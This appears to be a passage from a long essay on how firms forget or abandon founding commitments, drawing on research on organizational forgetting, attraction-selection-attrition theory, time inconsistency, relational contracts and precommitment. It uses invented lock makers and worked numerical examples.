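Here λ (lambda) is the share of experience that a yard retains from one month to the next. Their estimate was about 0.75. If a yard with the experience of 100 ships stopped building, it would have the equivalent of 75 after one month and 56 after two. After a year it would have about 3, because 0.75¹² is 0.032. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reports the same result from the study, which covered 13 yards, with only 3.2 percent of knowledge retained after a year.

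Working yards gained new experience as they lost the old, but on this estimate their total would eventually stop growing. A yard that finished 10 ships a month would level off at the experience of 40 ships, because the 10 new ships would then only offset the quarter of its experience that it lost each month. It would make little difference whether the yard had been open for two years or twenty.

The economist Peter Thompson disputed the estimate in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), using new data built from records in the US National Archives and allowing for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design slows down for a while, and in a model that leaves out the switch, that slowdown would look like forgetting. Thompson found rates of forgetting much smaller than earlier estimates, and possibly zero.

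Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate of the loss at 3 to 6 percent a month, or roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. Compounded over twelve months, the monthly rates give a wider range of 31 to 52 percent. A yard that stopped building with the experience of 100 ships would then keep the equivalent of 48 to 69 after a year, compared with 3 under the earlier estimate, though both estimates came from careful studies of the same shipyards.

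Aircraft makers provide another test. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a comparison of production costs before and after a strike by Nickelsburg and Pilarski, economists who had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas. Striking workers get out of practice, but supervisors and managers take their places on the line, so the company can keep its knowledge of how to build the plane if the managers have it. Hidalgo's essay, however, treats one of the aircraft they studied, Lockheed's L-1011, as a case where forgetting outpaced learning. Lockheed received few orders, the team kept changing, and the cost of building each plane rose from $20 million in 1975 to $29 million in 1982.

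Car-parts suppliers seem to have forgotten more slowly. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analysed 2,732 quality initiatives at 295 suppliers of one car manufacturer. Each year, suppliers lost more than 16 percent of the quality gains they had made through experience and 13 percent of those from deliberate initiatives. At a steady 16 percent, about 17 percent of a gain would remain after ten years. Suppliers kept more of their gains when they had built the knowledge into their technology. David and Brachet found in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* that staff turnover at ambulance companies caused about twice as much forgetting as the fading of individual skills.

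All these figures concern production skill, such as the labour needed to build a ship or the quality of a car part, so we can't use them to predict when a firm will forget a promise. A welder who stops welding gets worse at it, but not selling customer records takes no skill, so a value could last much longer than a skill. It could also disappear faster, because a shipyard soon notices if it forgets how to weld, while a company can forget why it refuses certain business and see no effect until a tempting offer arrives.

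The result on technology may partly apply here. If Birch's software could not export entry records, the restraint would depend less on what staff remembered. But someone who had forgotten the reason for the restraint might commission an export feature.

### Forgetting on purpose

Managers sometimes want people to forget. De Holan and Phillips's *Remembrance of things past?* uses case studies of international alliances to develop a theory of how and why organizations forget, and distinguishes accidental from deliberate forgetting. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* advises companies to work out what to keep and what they would be better off without. When IBM wanted a personal computer in the early 1980s, it put 12 engineers in Florida, away from its New York headquarters, and let them buy parts from outside, which went against the company's habits. Hidalgo's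 essay treats their success as a case where forgetting helped.

*Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* argues that when a firm introduces a new routine, it is important to remove the cues that prompt people to follow the old one. The same technique could end a safeguard. A manager at Alder who wanted to get rid of the second approval could delete the signature box from the form without having to argue that the rule was wrong, and in a few years nobody would remember that the rule had existed.

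Firms can also edit their histories. Michel Anteby and Virág Molnár's *Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity* (2012) examines 309 internal bulletins that a French aeronautics company issued over almost fifty years. The company saw itself as thoroughly French, but German engineers had played a large part in its early work after the Second World War. The bulletins repeatedly left out such awkward facts, or surrounded them with reminders of what staff valued about the company. Anteby and Molnár concluded that this selective history helped the company's identity last.

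This finding casts some doubt on the idea that commitments need an accurate memory. If Birch's newsletters never mentioned that its founder had nearly sold the entry records in a bad year, new staff would believe that the firm had always refused, and they might defend the pledge more fiercely as a result. They would also be less prepared for the next bad year. Silence can also help a company abandon a promise, as with the 320 firms that stopped mentioning their emissions targets. The bulletins show what the French company chose to print, but it is harder to know what employees remembered or told one another.

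### Designing a memory before the founders leave

Peter Bryant, a management scholar, thinks founders can influence what their firm will remember. *Imprinting by Design* (Bryant, 2014) starts from transactive memory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for the way people who work together rely on one another to remember things. One founder may recall the terms of the first loan and another the details of a failed product, and each knows whom to ask. The founders also share some memories, such as why they started the company.

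In Bryant's model, founders build this shared memory by going through events together, telling stories and deliberately assigning people to remember certain things. It then passes into the firm's routines, symbols and archives. Hewlett-Packard, for example, has preserved the garage where its founders began. When a founder leaves, the firm loses any memories that only that person held, even if colleagues still know whom they would have asked. The firm's account of its own past may also fragment.

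Bryant suggests that founders choose which memories to pass on. They might select a past failure and record the details in a database or an operating procedure. Alder's founder could have told every new employee about the detective and attached a short account to the approval form, so the second approver would know what to look for.

Bryant, however, wanted to make young firms more adaptable, and warned that a collective memory with a narrow view of the future could leave a company unable to change. A restraint is in part a decision not to adapt when adapting would be profitable, so a founder who used Bryant's methods to protect one would be using them for nearly the opposite purpose. He also presents no data for his model, and leaves later researchers to test whether such memory systems develop in new firms and last.

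### Trevor Kletz on accidents that happen again

Kletz came to similar advice by studying accidents. In most of his cases somebody had known how to prevent the accident, and the knowledge was often in a report. Pacciani and Mussio (2026), in *Why we forget lessons learned from collapsed bridges, burned towns*, make the same complaint about financial crises as well as physical disasters. Investigators write a report, the company makes changes and everyone moves on to more urgent work. The report stays in a file that the next generation of staff has little reason to open. Lessons can also fail to reach other plants, or other units of the same plant, a problem that recurred at DuPont's La Porte site.

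Kletz's main remedy was to add a note to every instruction and standard explaining why it exists, with an account of accidents it would have prevented. He wanted safety bulletins to describe old accidents as well as recent ones, control rooms to have a folder of past reports, and managers to check periodically that staff still followed the recommendations. He also advised against removing equipment or abandoning a procedure before finding out why it was there.

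The last piece of advice is probably the most useful for protecting a founder's restraint, because it shifts the burden of proof. Alder's operations manager would have to find out where the second approval came from before abolishing it, and might find the detective mentioned in an old file. If the file were gone, the manager would find nothing and could reasonably conclude that nobody had ever had a good reason for the rule.

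Kletz drew his advice from long experience, but he mostly collected failures. He had no comparable set of plants where people avoided an accident because they remembered an earlier one, and such successes are hard to find because nothing happens. His slip-plate case also shows the limits of a written record, since staff stopped using the plates despite the advice in their handbook.

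## Do hiring and departures preserve a firm's values or dilute them?

Kletz blamed forgotten safety lessons on staff turnover, since a plant replaces most of its people in about ten years. But turnover should do less harm if new hires share the values of the people they replace. An engineer who has always distrusted shortcuts may refuse to take one even without hearing about the fire it once caused.

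In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that firms tend to end up with people who are alike, starting with the founder's goals. For example, a founder who wants to build the most secure locks on the market creates a workplace that suits careful people and hires a few of them. Other careful people then find the firm attractive, managers select applicants who seem to fit, and employees who don't fit leave. As this cycle of attraction, selection and attrition repeats, the staff grow more alike, and their shared traits limit what the firm can do. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, sums up the theory as "the people make the place" and gives the example of accounting firms and advertising agencies, which differ because different kinds of people go into them.

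If Schneider is right, a founder's values can survive without statutes or anyone who remembers the founder. But hiring and departures have to keep selecting for those values after the founder has gone, when other people decide whom to hire.

### What the tests measured

The best-known test, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), used personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. Managers' personalities differed between organizations by more than chance would explain, and they also differed between industries. The managers completed the questionnaires on a leadership course, and most were white, middle-aged men, so they may not have been typical of their firms.

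Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, measured people at several points and found that staff within organizations became more alike, though to varying degrees. Selection contributed most to this, while attraction contributed most to the differences between organizations. Earlier tests had measured staff only once, and they objected that a difference between firms does not show that any firm is becoming more uniform. If staff average 40 on a scale of sociability at one firm and 60 at another, both firms could have started that way and kept the same mix of people for decades.

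Staff converged most on extraversion, which is little help in predicting whether they would keep a promise. Values are more relevant, but researchers have measured them less often. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) found that members of the same organization resembled one another in values as well as personality.

Even when employees share a firm's values, it is hard to tell whether they held those values before they were hired or acquired them at work. *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values* points out that earlier research designs did not separate the two. The difference matters when a new leader takes over, because people who picked up a value from their employer may drop it when the employer does.

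The evidence that companies attract applicants who share their values is weak. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA theory*, compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and with those of other people looking for similar work. Once he allowed for the type of work, applicants' values were no longer significantly related to the company they chose, so they seem to have been choosing an occupation. In an experiment by Bretz, Ash and Dreher, reported in *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organizations. Their choices were related to their need for achievement but to none of the other needs measured. A company famous for refusing certain business might attract more distinctive applicants than a water or power company, but neither study tested this.

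Studies of who leaves also give mixed results. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no support for the idea that departures make staff more alike. A 1991 study of 344 managers in four British organizations, which Billsberry reviews, found that senior managers were no closer to their organization's typical personality than junior ones, although they should have been if misfits tend to leave before reaching senior posts.

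The clearest evidence that people who don't fit in tend to leave comes from top management. A 1991 study by Susan Jackson and colleagues covered 939 executives in 93 top teams at American banks and financial companies. The more an executive differed from the rest of the team in age, education and experience, the more likely that executive was to leave. Teams also resembled the people they promoted from inside more than those they hired from outside. The study measured differences in background, not values, but executives like these would decide whether to keep a costly commitment.

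Together, these studies suggest that a firm's own hiring decisions matter more than who applies or who leaves. Many firms make those decisions carelessly. Schneider cites research by Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School, who found that employers make about 60 percent of hires without formally testing ability, job knowledge or aptitude. Cappelli told him that companies track how long hiring takes and what it costs, but rarely how good the hires are. If employers seldom check whether an applicant can do the job, they probably check even less often whether the applicant would object to breaking a promise.

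### Harrison and Carroll's simulation of a growing firm

Hiring, training and departures happen at once, so their effects are hard to separate in a real company. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a computer model of the three processes in a 1991 paper, *Keeping the Faith*, and developed it in a 2006 book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they have taken on the firm's culture. New hires' starting scores depend on how selective the firm is. Managers and colleagues then raise employees' scores, which otherwise decay. Employees leave because they fit badly or for unrelated reasons, such as a better job.

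*組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因* (Takahashi [髙橋], 2021), a Japanese study that rebuilt the model, summarizes the 1991 results. Selective hiring and intensive training by management strengthened the culture, as expected. But a fast-growing firm still settled at a high average score, and higher turnover made almost no difference.

Growth pulls a firm's average score towards that of its recruits, so faster growth raises the average if recruits arrive with higher scores than the existing staff, whose scores have been decaying. In the 1991 model, the firm was equally selective however fast it grew, so growth did not lower its recruits' scores.

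Takahashi thought this unrealistic, because a firm that needs a lot of people quickly has to accept applicants it would otherwise reject. The rebuilt model gives an applicant's chance of being hired as:

chance of being hired = C + (1 − C) × G / (1 − T)

C is the applicant's culture score from 0 to 1, G is the firm's growth rate and T is the share of staff who leave. When the firm is not growing, an applicant who scores 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being hired and one who scores 0.4 has a 40 percent chance. If the firm grows by 50 percent and loses 10 percent of its staff, their chances rise to 91 and 73 percent, so the stronger applicant goes from being twice as likely to be hired to about a quarter more likely.

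With this change, growth weakened the culture. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score fell by about two points when growth went from low to medium, and by another two when it went from medium to high. Takahashi acknowledged that the direction of this effect follows from how the model links growth to hiring. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether they assume a firm can stay selective while growing fast, and a simulation cannot show which assumption is right.

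In the rebuilt model, a little training also had little effect. Raising management's effort from low to medium added about two points to the average score, while raising it from medium to high added about seven. Once training outpaces decay, more employees have high scores and pass the culture on to the colleagues they meet.

The rebuilt model may be too optimistic about how colleagues influence each other. When two employees meet, the one with the lower score moves towards the one with the higher score, never the reverse. A committed employee's score can decay if they keep meeting less committed people, but no single meeting lowers it. In a real firm where most people have just arrived, the newcomers might persuade the veterans that the old rule is silly.

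In the rebuilt model, higher turnover strengthened the culture, by about 3.5 points and then another 2, because people with low scores are the most likely to leave over fit. In Takahashi's formula, this risk depends on (1 − C)³, where C is a person's score, so someone who scores 0.2 is 64 times as likely to leave over fit as someone who scores 0.8. Their replacements have already been through the firm's recruiting, so they tend to score higher than the people they replace.

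Carroll concluded that managers of merged companies can build a more uniform workforce by making it clear to some employees that they do not fit in, so that they leave voluntarily (Stanford GSB, 2006). He advised caution because the finding depends on the assumptions of a theoretical model. A leader who wanted to abandon a commitment could use the same method to push out the people who believed in it.

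Both models assume that the culture stays the same. If management changes course, the employees who most fully absorbed the old culture no longer fit and are the first to leave. Something like this seems to have happened in the Stanford start-ups, where a change of blueprint apparently drove out long-serving employees.

### An invented example, from 200 people to 5,000

Suppose Birch, the lock maker that pledged never to sell its entry records, has 200 employees, and 90 percent of them are committed to the pledge, meaning they would object if the firm broke it. Birch then grows to 5,000 by hiring 4,800 people, of whom 40 percent are committed when they arrive. These figures are invented.

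If nobody leaves or changes their mind, Birch has 180 committed employees from the early days and 1,920 among the new hires, for a total of 2,100 out of 5,000. Committed employees were once a large majority of the firm and are now 42 percent.

If training and the example of colleagues win over 30 percent of the 2,880 uncommitted hires, Birch gains 864 committed people and the committed share rises to about 59 percent. If Birch had instead hired more carefully, so that 60 percent of its hires arrived committed, the share would have been slightly higher, at 61 percent, even if nobody was won over afterwards.

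How many people Birch can win over probably depends on how fast it grows. If it takes ten years to reach 5,000, it grows by about 38 percent a year, and at the end of each year about 28 percent of its staff have been there less than twelve months. If it takes two years, it grows fivefold each year and that share is 80 percent, so most newcomers would be learning the job from other newcomers.

Departures can matter as much as hiring. Suppose Birch stays at 5,000 and replaces everyone who leaves with the same mix of recruits. Of every 100 recruits, 40 arrive committed and Birch wins over 18 of the other 60, so 58 end up committed. In the long run:

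committed / uncommitted = (58 / 42) × (exit rate of the uncommitted / exit rate of the committed)

| Who leaves more often | Long-run committed share |
|---|---|
| The uncommitted, at twice the rate of the committed | 73% |
| Neither | 58% |
| The committed, at twice the rate of the uncommitted | 41% |

Schneider's theory describes the top row. A firm with the same hiring and training may be in the bottom row if its leaders have started to weaken the pledge.

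An annual staff survey could easily miss the decline at first. If 20 percent of committed employees and 10 percent of the others leave each year, the committed share falls from 59 to 57 percent in the first year and to 49 percent after five years.

The example unrealistically treats everyone's commitment as equally useful. One committed person who has to approve every export of records may protect the pledge better than a thousand committed people in sales. The original 180 could also have disproportionate influence if Birch puts them in charge of hiring.

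### Staying to object or resigning in protest

Committed employees who think their firm is breaking its promise have to decide whether to stay. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People dissatisfied with a company, a membership organization or a government can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty makes some people stay when they could leave, but *Taking voice seriously* explains that Hirschman did not think staying necessarily meant keeping quiet. Customers worried about dangerous cars, for example, could jointly demand safer ones.

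Exit can also lead to change, because it signals to the organization that something is wrong. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* adds that people who leave are no longer complicit in what the organization does, and that voice, or objecting from within, is often more difficult and stressful than leaving. An employee who resigns can speak more freely, but can no longer vote against a bad decision, train a newcomer or refuse to sign a form.

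How much others learn from a resignation depends on how the person leaves. Kellerman, in *Follower's Choice*, distinguishes people who leave quietly from those who state their objection publicly as they go. If an engineer leaves Birch over a plan to sell entry records but quietly takes a better-paid job, the departure looks like ordinary turnover. Birch loses someone who would have defended the pledge, and neither its board nor its customers learn why the engineer left.

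The people who leave first are often those the organization most needs. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the most demanding customers, who would have complained most loudly, had switched to lorries. The railways could absorb the lost revenue because the state supported them. Similarly, a company can replace employees who resign in protest with people who do not share their objections, provided it can find enough of them.

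A few resignations may therefore do more good than many. If ten committed people publicly resign from the invented firm Birch, the share of staff who are committed stays at 59 percent, and the news may reach customers and regulators. If a quarter of the committed staff leave, the firm loses 741 people and the share falls to about 52 percent. The later departures probably add less publicity than the first ten, though a mass walkout could stop work if the firm couldn't replace them.

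Exit and voice can also support each other. By the time Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018, some employees had resigned, but most of the thousands who had signed the petition against it stayed. The resignations made it more credible that others would follow. Hirschman thought voice works best when people can leave but have not yet done so.

An employee who stays to defend a pledge can lose influence while making the firm look more open to objections than it is. Hirschman discussed a similar loss of influence among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, listened politely and discounted their objections as predictable. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to choose whether to stay or leave.

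### The cost of a staff that agrees

Schneider and his colleagues predicted that a firm whose people resembled one another would become ingrown and resist change. But a commitment that restrains a firm is meant to resist some kinds of change. In *Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations*, Carrillo and Gromb use an economic model to show that old, uniform organizations are reluctant to adopt a new culture when conditions change. They also argue that this inertia can be useful, because people invest more in skills and habits specific to a culture when they expect it to last.

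But people who share a belief may not notice when it is wrong. Everyone at Alder, the other lock maker, may be so sure the firm protects its customers' records that nobody asks whether a thief could copy them. A newcomer from a bank, who cares less about the pledge but has seen data stolen, might ask at once.

James March, a pioneer in the study of organizational learning, simulated this problem in 1991. In his model, employees learn from the organization's official beliefs, and those beliefs improve by drawing on employees whose views are more accurate. If newcomers adopt the official beliefs too quickly, everyone agrees before the organization has learned much, and its errors become permanent. According to Walker's *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts* (2018), this result shows that an organization needs some variety of belief to learn over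 the long term. March also found that moderate turnover could help because newcomers, though they know less on average than the people they replace, know different things.

March's simulation concerns beliefs that can be true or false, so it does not show that a firm needs employees who want to break its promises. A firm could hire people who agree on the promise but disagree about how to keep it and whether it is working. This is hard in practice because interviewers who look for "fit" may favour people with their own background and manner. Schneider describes research on American orchestras in which hiding musicians from the judges behind a screen increased a woman's chance of advancing in an audition by 50 percent. The judges had presumably believed they were choosing the best players. Managers who think they are hiring for the founder's values could make the same mistake and end up with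 staff who talk and dress alike but have never had to give up anything for the pledge.

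## Why would a leader break a promise that was sincere when made?

Suppose hiring has worked as intended at Birch, the imaginary lock maker, so everyone there, including the chief executive, sincerely intends to keep the pledge never to sell customers' entry records. Birch could still break the pledge because of time inconsistency, which occurs when a promise that was the best choice at the time is no longer the best choice when it has to be kept. This can happen to founders as well as successors, so a broken promise, such as Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause development, does not prove that the people who made it were lying.

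### How a good plan stops being good

The economist Robert Strotz argued in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that someone who has chosen the best possible plan generally won't stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected, because people tend to give extra weight to whatever is about to happen.

Suppose Birch's chief executive gives full weight to this year's money and half weight to money in any later year. In 2026 she expects a data broker to make an offer in 2028. Accepting would bring in $60 million that year and cost $100 million in lost business in 2029. Both dates are still in the future, so she compares $30 million with $50 million and sincerely promises to refuse. By 2028 she has learned nothing new, but the $60 million now counts in full and the loss still counts as $50 million, so she accepts.

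Strotz showed that this reversal never happens to someone who discounts the future at a constant rate, as a bank does when it charges the same interest rate every year. A company that evaluates all its projects that way should avoid the reversal, but a chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) found a version of the problem that does not depend on impatience. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

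Patents raise a similar problem. Once someone has invented a drug, society would gain by letting every manufacturer copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer would invest in the next drug. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers go wrong in these cases without being "stupid or evil". They do what is best at each moment, but people have already acted on what they expected policymakers to do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem can arise even in a society where everyone has the same tastes. The economics Nobel committee (2004) called this the key insight of the 1977 paper when it honoured the two men.

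Birch is in the same position as the government. Hospitals install its locks because of its pledge. Once the locks are installed, replacing them is expensive, so Birch has much less need of the pledge, while the records are still worth money.

### What a reputation has to be worth

Birch may keep the pledge anyway because it wants to sell more locks. Economists call such a pledge a relational contract, an informal promise that people keep for the sake of future dealings. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) explains when such a promise holds by comparing what a firm earns over time if it cooperates with what it earns if it cheats.

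Suppose customers' trust in the pledge earns Birch r every year. Selling the records would bring in an extra g once, but customers would find out and never trust Birch again, so Birch would lose r in every later year. The leader's discount factor, δ, is how much a dollar next year is worth to the leader today. A leader with a δ of 0.95 values a dollar next year the same as 95 cents now.

value of keeping the pledge = r + δr + δ²r + … = r / (1 − δ)

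value of breaking it = r + g

Keeping the pledge is at least as good as breaking it when r / (1 − δ) ≥ r + g, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ g / (g + r)

If trust earns Birch $10 million a year and the broker offers $90 million, a leader needs a δ of at least 90/100, or 0.90, to refuse. A leader with a δ of 0.95 refuses. If a second broker starts bidding and the offer rises to $190 million, the threshold becomes 190/200, or 0.95, and the same leader has no financial reason to prefer either choice. At $200 million the leader sells, even though their values and patience haven't changed.

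One can also treat the refusal as an investment. By turning down $90 million, Birch buys an income of $10 million a year, a return of about 11 percent. If the offer is $190 million, the return falls to about 5 percent, which the leader could earn elsewhere.

Gibbons and Henderson also consider the case where both sides know that the temptation may grow one day. Cooperating until it does can still be rational. Birch's pledge could therefore be sincere and useful to customers for twenty years, even if everyone could have predicted that it would fail at $200 million. In a related case, where the temptation rises and falls, the parties may cooperate fully when it is low and only partly when it is high. A firm that sold "anonymized" records only in good years for brokers would fit that pattern.

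Some evidence supports this account. Gibbons and Henderson cite a study of 161 countries between 1960 and 2006, in which governments nationalized foreign-owned oil assets 98 times. They did so more often when oil prices were high and when weak political institutions offered less protection against breaking a deal. In a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, people cooperated more when their game was more likely to continue. Neither study concerns corporate pledges, but both found that people break agreements more readily when they have more to gain or less to lose later.

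The formula assumes that customers notice and never forgive. If they forgave Birch after three years, breaking the pledge would cost it about $27 million in today's money, and an offer of $30 million would outweigh the loss. Most companies that missed their emissions targets suffered no visible penalty, so r may often be close to zero. If trust earned Birch only $1 million a year, a leader would need a δ of about 0.99 to refuse $90 million.

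### A leader who expects to leave

So far the leader has expected to stay at Birch indefinitely. Now suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year and cares about Birch's profits only while in the job. A dollar next year is worth 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, to the leader, because there is only an 80 percent chance of still being there. Since 0.76 is well below 0.90, the leader accepts the $90 million.

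The table shows the largest offer that different leaders would refuse if trust is worth $10 million a year and each has a δ of 0.95 before allowing for departure.

| Chance of leaving each year | Effective discount factor | Largest offer refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | $190 million |
| 2 percent | 0.93 | $135 million |
| 20 percent | 0.76 | $32 million |
| 50 percent | 0.48 | $9 million |
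| Certain to leave this year | 0 | Nothing |

A founder who plans to stay for decades might be in the second row and a hired successor in the third. If the broker offers $90 million, the founder refuses and the successor accepts. An observer would probably conclude that the successor had worse values, though both may believe in the pledge equally.

The calculation also gives a rough measure of conscience. If a leader in the third row refuses $90 million, concern for future profits explains about $32 million of the refusal. Something else, such as commitment in Amartya Sen's sense, must explain the other $58 million or so.

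### Passing on a good name

Founders eventually leave their firms. If future profit were their only reason to keep promises, they would break them all before leaving. In *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990), the Stanford economist David Kreps argued that they might not, because a reputation can belong to a firm, which outlasts the people who run it.

*Kreps (1990)* (2016), a set of notes on the chapter, works through a simple version. A customer decides whether to trust a seller, who can honour that trust and earn 1 or abuse it and earn 2. Each seller is in business for only one period, but buys the firm's name from the previous owner for a price p and can sell it to the next. A seller who honours trust gets p back by selling the name and ends up with 1. A seller who abuses it is left with a worthless name and ends up with 2 − p. Honouring trust therefore earns more if p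 is greater than 1, even though no seller expects to see the same customer again.

In Birch's case, a clean name that earns $10 million a year from next year on is worth $190 million to a buyer with a discount factor of 0.95. If the buyer would find out about the broken promise, an owner who plans to sell the company next week would lose $190 million from the sale price by accepting the broker's $90 million. The owner therefore has no more reason to break the promise in the last week than in any other.

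If the buyer has only a 30 percent chance of discovering the breach before paying, the expected loss is $57 million and the owner takes the broker's money. The chance of discovery must be at least 47 percent to deter the owner. Secret breaches are therefore a serious problem for Kreps's solution, and so are unclear ones. Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective* that when something unforeseen happens, people may disagree about whether the employer has acted fairly, even after seeing everything the employer did.

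Most departing chief executives do not own the company, so they cannot sell its name. They would need a similar incentive to keep its promises, such as shares that they cannot sell until several years after leaving. Even then, the shares would give them a reason to keep a pledge only if investors valued it enough for the share price to fall when the company broke it.

The name is also valuable only because people expect later owners to protect it. According to the notes on Kreps's chapter, other outcomes are possible, including one in which customers never trust anyone because they expect abuse, and the good outcome is the most fragile. A reputation may also pass to someone who does not deserve it. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled a market in which customers cannot see a firm change hands, and found no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names.

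Separating owners from managers can help a firm resist short-term temptations, according to theory and experiments by Thomas Rietz of the University of Iowa and his colleagues, reported in Business Record's *University Research*. They also found that firms were more likely to cheat if they knew they could repair their reputation afterwards, and that this problem was worse in companies run by their owners. A founder who owns and runs the company may therefore not be the best protector of its name. The table above assumes that managers care only about profits during their own time in the job, which may be too pessimistic about hired managers and too generous to founders.

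### Whether people understand the promise

Gibbons and Henderson distinguish between whether others believe any informal promise (its credibility) and whether they understand it (its clarity). The reputation condition deals only with credibility.

The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric shows why promises need to be clear. For decades it paid its workers in Cleveland large bonuses that both sides considered fair, although it had no formula for them. Then its foreign expansion lost so much money that the company made an overall loss, while Cleveland's earnings were at record levels. Nobody had needed to ask before whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln decided that it depended on Cleveland's and borrowed money to pay the bonuses.

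A similar misunderstanding at the investment bank CS First Boston ended worse. Its bankers thought their bonuses should match those at rival banks, while its Swiss owner, Credit Suisse, thought bonuses should reflect the bank's own results. For two years the whole industry did badly, so both rules led to the same bonuses. In the third year First Boston improved but did worse than its rivals, and Credit Suisse raised bonuses but kept them below those at rival banks. Many of the most prominent bankers left because they believed Credit Suisse was breaking a promise that it thought it was keeping.

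A leader can break a promise as other people understand it without realizing they have done so. A leader can also claim a misunderstanding as an excuse. Gibbons and Henderson note that when someone acts unexpectedly, the other side has to work out whether the cause is miscommunication or gaming.

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. But narrow rules can fail when circumstances change. In *Building an Equilibrium* (2021), Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues tested this by pairing buyers and sellers in a repeated trading game. The players could write a non-binding agreement before trading, knowing that the game would change but not how. Pairs who agreed on a broad principle earned more after the change than pairs who agreed only on a narrow rule.

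The researchers then nudged other pairs to write principles. More pairs did, and more chose the efficient quality immediately after the change. But some buyers paid less than sellers expected, the pairs fell into conflict, and their long-run earnings did not improve. Perhaps the pairs who wrote principles unprompted already understood each other better. If so, a founder can't make a pledge robust just by adding a sentence about its spirit.

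Birch could combine the two by keeping the flat rule against selling entry records and adding the principle that it will not make money from knowing where its customers are. Outsiders could check whether Birch was following the rule, and the principle would cover products the founder never imagined. The principle would help only if customers and managers had discussed enough hard cases to interpret it the same way.

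### Successors who gain by breaking the promise

Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988) that some people buy companies partly to break the companies' promises. At the time, investors were buying American companies against the wishes of their managers, and the companies' share prices usually rose. Many economists took the rise as proof that the new owners would run the companies better.

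In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers argued that most of the gain to shareholders from these takeovers probably came from other people's losses. An employee may spend years learning skills that are useful at only one company, and a supplier may build equipment for one customer, because they trust the company to treat them well later. No court would enforce these promises. In the paper's theory, shareholders who want people to rely on such promises hire trustworthy managers and make them hard to remove. A hostile buyer removes the managers anyway and keeps what the company would have paid to honour its word. Shleifer and Summers accepted that some takeovers may also improve efficiency, so a rise in the share price cannot show how much of the gain came from broken promises.

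Suppose the broker's offer for Birch's records rises to $250 million, and the chief executive still refuses on principle. A buyer who took over Birch and accepted the offer would lose a reputation worth $190 million but gain $60 million overall. That buyer could outbid anyone who meant to keep the pledge by up to $60 million. Kreps's market for reputations protects the pledge while the offer is below $190 million, but above that it tends to transfer the firm to a buyer who will break it.

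Founders with a controlling vote can block such a takeover, so Shleifer and Summers's argument gives some support to arrangements like Google's shares with ten votes each. But Google deleted its weapons exclusion even with those shares in place.

### Tying a later leader's hands

Strotz described two ways to deal with a future self who will want something different. One is to promise only what that future self will do. If Birch's founder expects every successor to sell customers' records if offered $100 million, she might promise customers a share of any sale, or promise to delete records after 30 days so that there is little to sell. Such a promise is less impressive, but customers can rely on it.

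His other strategy was precommitment, which means removing the tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. He opened his paper with the lines in which Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A company can also ask to be released, so precommitment has to involve someone who will refuse. A penalty that Birch's board can cancel gives no protection once the board wants to cancel it. A contract that lets each hospital sue is stronger, because Birch would have to persuade hundreds of hospitals to give up that right.

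A penalty only has to cover the gap between the offer and the leader's existing reasons to refuse it. The leader with a 20 percent chance of leaving already has reasons to refuse worth about $32 million, so a personal penalty of about $58 million would offset the rest of a $90 million offer. Few individuals could pay that much, which is one reason to place the penalty on the firm or take the decision away from the leader.

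Kydland and Prescott also suggested a delay. Congress could pass economic policy rules that took effect only after two years, except in emergencies. If any change to Birch's pledge took two years to take effect, the broker might have gone elsewhere, and the current chief executive might have left before the money arrived. Customers would also have time to replace their locks.

A firm can also delegate the decision to someone who cares more about the promise than the firm does. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed this for central banks, which are tempted to raise employment temporarily by allowing inflation. He showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People then correctly expect lower inflation.

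Birch's equivalent would be a privacy officer who cares about the pledge more than the shareholders do and has the final say on any sale. The officer would need a fixed term so that the chief executive couldn't appoint someone more agreeable as soon as a large offer arrived. Some AI companies have given trusts or special classes of shares a role in their governance for similar reasons.

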